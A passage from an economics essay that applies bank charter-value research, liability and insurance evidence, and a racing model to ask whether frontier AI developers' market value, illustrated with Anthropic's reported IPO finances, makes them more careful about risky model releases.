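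Furlong and Kwan followed American banking companies from 1986 to 2003. Charter value clearly restrained risk-taking in the earlier years, when it was low on average. It later rose substantially, but its effect weakened. Furlong and Kwan connect the weaker effect with two changes that had already made banks safer. Banks held much more capital by then, and new rules and closer supervision had made their borrowing costs more sensitive to risk.

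On this explanation, there was less risk-taking left for franchise value to deter, so its weaker effect does not mean that owners had stopped caring about their future profits. But the industry had also become more concentrated, with the ten largest banking companies' share of its assets rising from about 35 percent in 1992 to 61 percent in 2004. A company that large might expect the government to rescue it, and that expectation would raise its market value while giving it less reason to be careful.

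In *Charter value, risk-taking and systemic risk in banking*, Bakkar, Rugemintwari and Tarazi (2020) studied banks in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, before, during and after the global financial crisis. They measured each bank's own risk and its contribution to risk across the financial system. Before the crisis, higher charter value was associated with more of both kinds of risk at very large banks and at large American and European banks. According to a 2019 record of the study, *Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis*, this pattern came mostly from very large banks and from large banks that were trying to grow quickly.

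During and after the crisis the relationship reversed, and higher charter value was associated with lower risk. This does not show that owners had become cautious again, because a bank that took large risks before 2007 would have lost much of its market value in the crash and would also have looked dangerous, even if its managers had since become careful. The pre-crisis result is harder to dismiss. It shows that a high market value was not a reliable sign of a careful bank, although it does not show whether high value led banks to take more risk or risky business made them look more valuable.

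*Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2023) offers a theoretical model that is one possible explanation for these changes. In the model, franchise value rises and falls with the business cycle, and the incentive to make risky loans changes with it. Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter also argue that central banks' unusual policies may have increased franchise value and so encouraged banks to buy low-risk government securities instead of making loans.

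Silicon Valley Bank had a valuable franchise as the main lender and deposit-taker for American start-ups, but it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which carried little risk of default but lost value when interest rates rose. Its customers talked to one another, and most of their deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. When they became worried, they withdrew $42 billion in a single day. One failure cannot show how franchise value affects banks in general, but this one shows that a firm with a valuable franchise can misjudge a familiar risk, and that the franchise can disappear within days if it depends on customers who are free to leave.

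### Oil wells, airlines and the 737 MAX

When an insured bank fails, the deposit insurer bears most of the loss, but it can inspect the bank and charge it premiums. People who live near a leaking oil well usually have no such arrangement with the company that drilled it. Trout argues that such third parties are protected mostly by liability.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers could have too few assets to pay for the pollution from their wells, leaving the state to deal with it. After Texas began requiring producers to post a bond or similar security to help pay for any clean-up they failed to do, small producers' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

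This is good evidence that companies take more care when they cannot use bankruptcy to avoid their liabilities. It is less direct evidence about franchise value, because the rule changed what producers would have to pay, not what they expected to earn. Some of the improvement may also have come from the companies that sell bonds or insurance, which have their own reasons to check on customers and turn away the worst of them. The larger companies' better records are similarly hard to interpret, because these companies had more to lose but may also have had better engineers.

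*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller airlines.

The link between profit and accidents may exist because profitable airlines are careful to protect their future profits, or because they have enough money for maintenance and training. The difference matters for policy because a company that fears losing future profits will spend money on safety without being told to, while a company that merely has the money may not. Airline passengers are also customers who can switch to another airline, so even from a clear result we could learn little about companies whose accidents harm people who aren't their customers.

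Boeing is a counter-example to the idea that firms with more to lose take fewer risks. In early 2019 it was worth more than $200 billion, and Airbus was its only serious rival in large passenger jets. Boeing had launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing plane. Software on the MAX could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States.

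Boeing's managers might have believed before the first crash that the chance of disaster was tiny, but afterwards they knew that the software had played a part. Boeing warned pilots and began work on a software fix, but the plane stayed in service. Taking it out of service would have been expensive, and customers might have turned to Airbus. In terms of the restraint condition, waiting would itself have cost Boeing part of its franchise. The accidents cost Boeing a great deal, but it survived the second crash and kept part of its franchise because airlines had few other places to buy planes.

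Boeing's case shows that a very valuable franchise does not ensure caution, even in an industry with strict safety rules and a long record of accidents to learn from. It does not show how often valuable companies behave this way, since people study Boeing because its planes crashed. It also does not show what a less valuable Boeing would have done, and a manufacturer close to bankruptcy might have taken more risks.

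### What carries over to an AI developer

Gan argues that the Texas results should apply to any banking institution that borrows money, has government insurance, earns extra profit from its current business and has future opportunities. A frontier developer has future opportunities but no insured deposits, so part of the problem that franchise value helps solve in banking is smaller in AI.

The Texas oil producer is the closest parallel for harm to strangers. Boomhower's result supports the view that companies take more care when they must pay for a larger share of the harm, and that mechanism isn't specific to oil. The mechanism would be weaker for a disaster too large for any bond or insurance policy to cover.

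The Texas thrifts suggest that a sudden loss of profit would make some developers more careful and others more reckless, depending on their prospects. This seems likely for a developer with large debts or other fixed commitments, but less certain for one that relies on shareholders' money, unless the gamble mainly endangers third parties.

Demsetz and colleagues found that valuable banks became safer by raising more capital and diversifying their loans, but kept lending much as before. A valuable AI developer might likewise begin with the precautions that interfere least with its main business, such as keeping more cash in reserve or buying insurance. These would help it survive an accident but would not make its models safer. Delaying a release or limiting what a model can do would cost more, and a strong balance sheet is not evidence that a developer is doing either.

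Thrift managers knew that property development was riskier than ordinary mortgages, so Gan could treat investing in it as a deliberate choice to take risk. An AI developer may not know how dangerous a new model is, so the same franchise value may restrain the developer less.

The size of the banking effects does not carry over to AI developers. The estimate that volatility falls by 3.6 percent for each percentage point of franchise value describes American bank shares between 1986 and 1994. A developer's share price, if it has one, would move mostly with news about customers and rivals, so it would be a poor measure of the chance of a serious accident. Gan could compare thrifts that faced different numbers of competitors in different towns, but frontier developers largely compete in the same market. There are also too few developers and serious accidents to repeat the bank studies with accident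 rates.

A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful, particularly during a boom. Investors may be paying for rapid growth, the expectation of a government rescue, or profits that depend on the risks that worry regulators. In banking, one could not tell from the share price whether investors were paying for these or for a franchise that makes owners cautious.

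## How much do frontier developers stand to lose, and from which harms?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented finances of any company whose main business is frontier AI. It filed a share prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026, amended it in November and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Within a week, investors valued it at between $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion, depending on how one counts the shares. Most of that value depends on future profits. Anthropic's owners could lose a great deal, but the worst accidents could cause other people losses many times larger.

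### What investors think Anthropic is worth

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in 2026, though growth slowed in the third quarter. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. The first-quarter amounts are the half-year totals in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) minus the second-quarter amounts.

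| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 132% | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but this is a poor measure of how the business performed, because most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss.

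Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on existing shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which means also counting shares it may still have to issue, such as those behind staff options (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The first trade, at $111.50, implied a diluted value of about $2 trillion. The shares closed that day just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By the following Tuesday they had fallen to $77.90 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic's Record IPO Pop Has Vanished*), a price that implies a value of about $1 trillion on existing shares, or $1.4 trillion diluted.

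Anthropic's market value includes a lot of cash, which is not franchise value. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing raised $93.5 billion, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Ignoring fees and anything it has spent since September, Anthropic has about $250 billion. Subtracting this from its market value leaves roughly $800 billion to $1,200 billion. The franchise value is lower than that, because the remainder includes models and equipment that a rival could pay to reproduce.

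The earlier examples used a franchise of $1,000 billion only for easy arithmetic, but that is about the right size for Anthropic. The $20 billion gain from a risky release is a little more than the company's third-quarter revenue.

The share price is an unreliable measure, though. It fell 30 percent between the first trade and the following Tuesday, and the company's prospects can hardly have worsened that much in three working days.

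### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Outsiders know much less about OpenAI. It has filed confidentially for a listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), but has postponed the listing until 2027. It has not yet published a prospectus, so there are no public audited accounts from which to estimate its franchise value, and most figures come from the company's statements or from unnamed sources in the press.

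Google and Meta publish audited accounts, but both earn most of their money from advertising, and each company's share price reflects its whole business. Suppose AI accounts for $500 billion of a company's $4 trillion value. If an accident destroyed only the AI business, the owners would lose an eighth of their investment and the company would survive, while a company that sells only AI might not survive a similar accident.

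But a conglomerate has more to lose in a lawsuit. A court could make it pay damages out of its advertising profits, so it is less likely to be judgment-proof. Angry customers and governments might also punish its other businesses. Its owners therefore have less reason to fear losing their AI franchise and more reason to fear liability, so their caution depends more on whether the law would hold them responsible.

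Google also has an unusual interest in the survival of its competitor Anthropic. At the $83 offer price, its stake in the company was worth more than $100 billion. An accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation would hurt both Google's own AI business and the value of that stake.

### Will the profits last?

Suppose a developer expects a profit of π next year, and the profit then shrinks by a fraction d every year. If investors discount future money at a rate r, the franchise is worth

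V = π / (r + d)

At a discount rate of 10 percent, $50 billion a year is worth $500 billion if it lasts forever, but only about $83 billion if it halves every year. The last column shows how this affects a developer that could gain $20 billion from a risky release and would lose its whole franchise in an accident.

| Yearly decline in profit | Franchise value ($ billion) | Accident probability above which the owners hold back |
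|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 4% |
| 10% | 250 | 8% |
| 20% | 167 | 12% |
| 50% | 83 | 24% |

All four companies earn the same profit next year. The owners of the last company expect little profit after that, so they would accept six times as much risk as the owners of the first.

There are good reasons to expect Anthropic's profits to fade unless it keeps improving its models. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time, and that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. NDTV Profit points to cheaper competitors such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run.

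Prices are falling too. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through both a lower price and greater efficiency, and that it kept its profit margins. So lower prices have not yet meant lower profit on each sale, but customers have learned to expect a better deal every few months.

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to run its models for customers, or 66 cents after marketing and payments to partners. At least two-thirds of its computing bill went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic would be extremely profitable if it could stop that spending and keep its customers. But if it must keep spending just to match its rivals, most of the 66 cents is a cost of staying in business, and the franchise is worth much less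 than the margin suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes a business plan that requires continued spending, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help to build their successors.

However, the company reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than half of its larger customers now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. Businesses that rely on several products may find it harder to leave. But spending can grow this fast in any new market, and the growth does not show whether customers would stay if a rival's model were clearly better.

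A valuation near $1 trillion suggests that investors expect the profits to grow and then last for many years. Restraint depends on whether the people who approve a release expect this too. If they think their lead will disappear within a year, then under the restraint condition they have little reason to wait, however optimistic investors are.

### Commitments that work like debt

Anthropic has very little ordinary debt, only $6.2 billion of convertible notes issued to Amazon. But it has committed to spending very large sums on computing, much of it before knowing whether customers will want the capacity.

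Press totals for these promises differ because they count different things. Reuters took the lowest, at least $518 billion over a decade, from an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. About 80 percent of that either could not be canceled or was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) cites Fortune's total of $542 billion to $567 billion, of which $417 billion is in agreements and the rest is capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion in the October filing by combining contracts with very different terms.

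Anthropic then gave its own total for its compute commitments, which was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. The total covers purchases and leases. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

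Even a signed contract may let a developer leave early. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic can end a SpaceX lease from 2027 with 90 days' notice. They contrast this with a $110 billion deal with Amazon that runs until 2036. The 80 percent figure describes the earlier $518 billion total, so it may not hold for the $900.9 billion. The binding part is probably well above $400 billion, since 80 percent of the earlier total is already $414 billion.

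A binding contract for computing resembles a loan because the developer must pay whether business is good or bad. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in cash and must pay $70 billion for computing by the end of the year. If it tests its new model carefully, it will earn $10 billion after other costs. That leaves it $10 billion short, and its owners could lose everything. If it releases the model early and nothing goes wrong, it will earn $30 billion, pay its bills and keep its franchise. The owners have the same reason to gamble as the owners of a failing bank. If the developer could cancel $20 billion of its contracts, it would survive without the early release.

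Anthropic is far from this position. It has about $250 billion, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. But it expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, so the payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. At its third-quarter pace, its revenue is about $68 billion a year. The company must therefore keep growing or raising money to meet commitments it has already made.

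Two financing arrangements make a shortfall more dangerous. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to notes of up to $42 billion that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, so a balance of $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Rijo also reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic missed them, it might lose that money just when it needed it.

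A company with a valuable franchise can usually cover a temporary shortfall by selling shares. The danger is greatest if investors lose confidence during the shortfall, because the franchise then falls in value while the payments it owes stay the same. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest suppliers, might be more willing than a bank to renegotiate, because they own large stakes in the company and would lose money if it failed. This makes a desperate gamble less likely, but it may also lead the owners to expect a rescue after a bad decision.

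Commitments also make delaying a model expensive for a healthy company. The $70.7 billion works out to about $190 million a day. The developer can use some of the capacity for research or older models, but if customers wanted the new one, part of that money is wasted.

### Harm that the owners do not count

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. A developer that caused harm on that scale could lose at most the value of the company, which limits how strongly franchise value can deter it.

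Take the $20 billion gain and the $1,000 billion franchise again, and suppose an accident would destroy the company and also do $10,000 billion of damage to other people. That is about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The owners still hold back only once the probability of an accident exceeds 2 percent. Someone who counted everybody's losses would hold back above

20 / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.18 percent

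Between these two figures, the owners gain from the release, but society as a whole, including the owners, loses. The franchise would have to be worth $11 trillion, roughly ten times what Anthropic is worth, to make the owners as careful as they should be.

The calculation leaves out the model's benefits to customers beyond what they pay for it. These could be large, and counting them would raise the 0.18 percent figure. But some of the developer's gain may be business taken from rivals, which is no gain to society.

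The gap is smaller for accidents that mainly hurt customers, who can stop buying. It is larger when a criminal uses a model to attack a stranger's network, because the victim may never discover which model the criminal used. Franchise value hardly matters for damage that builds up slowly from many companies' products, because no single company expects to lose its franchise over it.

A company can also lose franchise value by being cautious. According to Nolan, Donald Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The prospectus warns that the dispute could seriously damage the company's reputation however the courts rule.

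An accident that killed everyone would wipe out the value of every company, but the restraint condition counts it as no worse than bankruptcy, because owners can lose their franchise only once. In either case, they would hold back if the chance of the accident were above 2 percent. The condition leaves out the loss of their own lives and their families, which most people would mind more than losing the money. But even with those losses included, each owner would count only a handful of the eight billion lives lost.

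The danger from other companies can even make a developer less careful. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that another company's model causes a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the developer's business. Investors should then value the developer's profits as if they were shrinking by about 5 percent a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, this reduces the value of a steady $50 billion annual profit from $500 billion to about $333 billion. The owners have less future profit to protect, so they will accept more risk today.

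### Making developers pay for the harm

*Strict liability*, under which a developer would pay for an accident even if it had been careful, works well when the company can afford the damages. In the table, a contained accident costs the developer a tenth of its $1,000 billion franchise and does $500 billion of damage to others. A catastrophe destroys the company and does $10,000 billion of damage. The gain from the risky release is still $20 billion, and the company has no assets besides its franchise.

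| Accident probability above which the developer should or would hold back | Contained accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, if they pay no damages | 20% | 2% |
| Owners, under strict liability | 3.3% | 2% |
| Counting everyone's losses | 3.3% | 0.18% |

Strict liability makes the owners exactly as careful as they should be about the contained accident, but it doesn't make them any more careful about the catastrophe, because that would leave the company with nothing to pay damages.

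Victims must also show that the model caused their loss, which is hard when a person misused it or when several models could have given the same help. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a lawsuit by a coalition of advocacy groups accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Courts normally award damages after harm has happened, which may be too late for the worst harms.

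To get around this problem, law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay while it still had money. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur, and experts disagree about such estimates by factors of a hundred or more. Another objection is that developers would hold back useful models, because they would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

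*Compulsory insurance* would require a developer to buy cover before releasing a model. The developer would pay for the risk in advance, and an insurer that expected to pay claims would have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work. This helps only if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance reduces what a developer loses in an accident without giving it another reason to be careful.

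The amount of cover matters as much as the price. If a policy covers the first $100 billion of harm and the chance of an accident is 1 percent, a fair premium is about $1 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer about $500 million in premiums, a weak reason to give up a $20 billion gain. Much larger policies may not exist. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers also have almost no record of serious AI accidents to base prices on.

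Nuclear power uses both remedies. In the 1950s American insurers would cover only $60 million in claims per reactor, and companies did not want to build reactors while larger claims could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy private insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total. Congress later replaced most of the government cover with a pool, to which every operator must contribute if one operator's accident costs more than its insurance covers. Insurance and the pool together now provide about $16 billion. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

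The Price-Anderson Act's pool gives every nuclear operator a financial reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. Frontier developers have no such arrangement, and a similar pool for them would have only a few contributors, whereas there are dozens of American nuclear plants. If five developers promised $100 billion each, the pool would cover 5% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Critics of the Act also object that its liability cap is a subsidy, because it lets the industry avoid paying for the worst risks it creates.

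Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima plant, Tokyo Electric, strictly liable without a cap, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance, about $1.5 billion at the time. After the meltdowns in 2011, claims far exceeded both the insurance and what the company could pay. The government financed the compensation and took control of Tokyo Electric, which still supplies electricity that the country could not do without.

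### Who inside the company has a long-run stake?

Someone who owns 1 percent of a developer gets 1 percent of the gain from a risky release and bears 1 percent of the loss from an accident, so the size of the holding doesn't affect how much risk the owner will accept. That depends on how soon the owner can sell and what else they would gain or lose.

Anthropic's seven co-founders can sell much of their financial stake without giving up control. They jointly control one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share has no economic rights, so the votes do not depend on how much ordinary stock the founders keep. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the listing. The co-founders generally cannot sell their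 remaining shares for up to a year.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety, saying "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' votes prevent impatient shareholders from removing them, which makes this promise easier to keep. But the same votes mean outsiders could not easily enforce the promise if the founders changed their minds.

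Staff have a shorter horizon than permanent owners. Most existing shareholders can sell everything within 180 days, and employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day. If an employee plans to sell in six months, and only a quarter of the risk from a new model falls within that time, the employee would accept a total accident probability of up to 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for a permanent owner. This assumes that buyers do not notice the risk, since otherwise the share price would fall before the employee could sell.

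Outside investors mostly lack the votes to slow or hurry a release, though some have good reasons to be cautious. NDTV Profit reports an estimate that index funds, which buy shares in nearly every large company, could buy up to 30 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026. Such broadly invested shareholders would lose far more from a disaster that damaged the whole economy than from the failure of Anthropic alone. Amazon and Google have mixed interests, because they own part of Anthropic, compete with it and sell it computing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. Slower growth at Anthropic would reduce both their sales and the value of their shares in it.

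The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They gain nothing from an early release and lose no money if the company fails, so franchise value does not affect their decisions. They are therefore free to give full weight to harm to other people, which Anthropic's directors must also consider because the company is a public benefit corporation. But the trustees face no financial penalty if they choose badly. Mowshowitz doubts that they will be a strong check on safety, because the trust looks like an ordinary governance body and the founders and employees together can overrule it.

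## Does a valuable developer slow down when rivals are racing it?

A valuable developer has a reason to slow down if it would keep most of its value after falling behind a rival, but if it would lose much of that value, being worth more gives it a stronger reason to hurry. A developer's total value is therefore not enough to predict whether competition will make it careful or reckless.

### The restraint condition with a rival

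A rival enters the restraint condition through w, the share of franchise value that a developer loses by waiting. The developer releases the model if the immediate gain and the value it would lose to the rival together exceed the expected loss from an accident:

g + (w − p × L) × V > 0

A larger V makes the developer more willing to wait if w is smaller than p × L, and more willing to release if w is larger. The table shows what the owners gain on average by releasing instead of waiting. As before, g is $20 billion, p is 2 percent, and an accident would destroy the company, so L is 1.

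| Franchise value ($ billion) | Gain from release if waiting costs no franchise value | If waiting costs 1% of it | If waiting costs 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +10 | +15 | +35 |
| 1,000 | 0 | +10 | +50 |
| 3,000 | −40 | −10 | +110 |

If waiting costs 1 percent, a $1 trillion developer releases the model and a $3 trillion developer holds it back. At 5 percent, all three developers release it, and the most valuable one gains the most.

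How much a developer loses by waiting depends on whether its rival releases early. Suppose two identical developers are each worth $1,000 billion. If only one releases early, it takes 5 percent of the other's franchise value. Each early release also has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that makes both companies fail. The next table shows one developer's average result in billions of dollars, adding the two risks to get 4 percent if both release early.

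| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −70 |
| Developer releases | +50 | −20 |

The developer is $50 billion better off releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both release, and each ends up $20 billion worse off than if both had waited. If each company were worth $3,000 billion, both would still release, and each would end up $100 billion worse off than if both had waited. A larger franchise gives them more to gain from an agreement to wait, but without an agreement neither has a reason to wait.

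*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal version of this argument. In its model, developers decide once how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first.

### A race for a prize

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the value a developer keeps if it loses a race from the value it gets only by winning. (Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is not the Gan who studied the Texas thrifts.) The race takes place during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

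Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. Spending more on capability research ends the period sooner, which leaves less time for safety research to make the models safer. A catastrophe at any developer leaves all of them with nothing.

Every developer that survives has a value B. One of them also wins a prize, the extra value that comes from reaching a capability before its rivals. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. Each developer tries to maximise

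(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for time taken) × (B + chance of winning × prize)

Li Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A small cumulative hazard nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, so 0.01 means about a 1 percent chance. A larger one exceeds the probability, and 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

The central result is a hurdle. It states how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay by every developer would have to remove before a single developer would choose to wait that month:

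hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × q

where:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate.
- k is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning. At Li Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- q is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which equals prize / (prize + N × B).

With three developers, r is 0.25 percent and q is one-half. A developer that arrives a month later loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because of the delay and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. But a developer that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. A joint delay must therefore be worth three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, before any one of them will wait.

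If a common rule makes all three developers slow down together, none of them falls behind, and the delay removes the full amount of hazard. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent, which is 33 times lower.

The table shows what this difference does in Li Gan's main scenario.

| Who is developing, and how | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
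|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Each developer races harder when it has more rivals. Li Gan holds B and the prize fixed when adding developers, but in practice more competition would probably also reduce B. That would make the prize a larger share of the total and raise the hurdle further.

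Developers in the model also use some of their safety gains to go faster. If every racing developer had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent, each would raise capability research from 50 percent to 75 percent, which is all that remained. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 percent to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would leave a risk of 4 percent. For this reason, Li Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race. The accord covers safety controls and audits but lets each company set its own speed.

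### Two developers worth the same can behave differently

The hurdle depends on the prize's share of total value but not on the total. Doubling both B and the prize therefore doubles each developer's value without changing how hard it races.

Suppose B is $100 billion and the prize is $300 billion. Three evenly matched developers each expect $100 billion plus a one-in-three chance of $300 billion, or $200 billion, before counting delay and catastrophe. The other rows of the table show three ways to double this to $400 billion. The research shares and risks come from Li Gan's results for the same prize shares, with the other inputs fixed.

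| | B ($ billion) | Prize ($ billion) | Expected value of each developer ($ billion) | Hurdle (% a month) | Capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 300 | 200 | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Double both | 200 | 600 | 400 | 8.25 | 50% | 75% |
| Raise only B | 300 | 300 | 400 | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
| Raise only the prize | 100 | 900 | 400 | 12 | 95% | 81% |

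An investor would pay the same for a developer in any of the last three rows, but the chance of catastrophe ranges from 49 percent to 81 percent. Franchise value restrains a developer when it consists of profits the developer would keep even if it came second, such as income from customers who would find it hard to leave. When most of the value comes from the chance of winning, it pushes the developer to hurry. If a company's customers can leave at any time and its profits may fade quickly, as Anthropic's might, more of its value may depend on winning.

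Even a very large B would not make developers as careful as a common rule would. If B grew until the prize hardly mattered, the hurdle would fall to N × r, or 0.75 percent. That is three times the hurdle under a common rule, because a developer that waits alone removes only a third of the hazard.

*Open source* removes the race in a different way. If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and Li Gan shows that developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This result assumes that B and the prize stay the same, which is hard to believe if rivals can copy everything a developer discovers. The model also leaves out publication delays and the help that publication gives foreign competitors.

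### What the numbers assume

These numbers describe a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Li Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The 50 percent research share is also an assumption, and Li Gan chose k so that three racing developers would settle on it. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be for developers to race this hard, but it cannot show that real developers do.

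The gap is smaller if racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. The hurdle for three racing developers is then 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent.

The measured importance of the prize also depends on the order in which the causes of risk are removed. Racing developers take more risk than they would under a common rule because they ignore part of the hazard they create and because they compete for the prize. Li Gan calculates that removing the competition closes 91 percent of this gap in risk if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done last. The average is 65 percent, or 44 percent in the less dangerous scenario.

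The model holds only if delay makes development safer, which is not always true. A powerful AI system can cause harm for as long as it is in use, so a slower developer is exposed for longer at each stage. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of k makes a 50 percent research share stable. In the nine-month case, if its rivals stay at 50 percent, a developer does better either by racing as fast as possible or by almost stopping than by staying at 50 percent too.

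The model's most important omission for the question of franchise value is current revenue. Developers receive B and perhaps the prize at the end of the race, but the money they earn from customers along the way does not count. Leaving it out could bias the result in either direction. Current revenue gives a developer a reason to slow down, because it can earn more today by moving computing power from research to customers, but also a reason to hurry, because customers may leave if its models fall behind.

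Li Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), does count the services that customers receive, but it models only one developer, overseen by a regulator. It represents the threat from a rival with a 12-month limit on any delay.

### When developers earn money until disaster strikes

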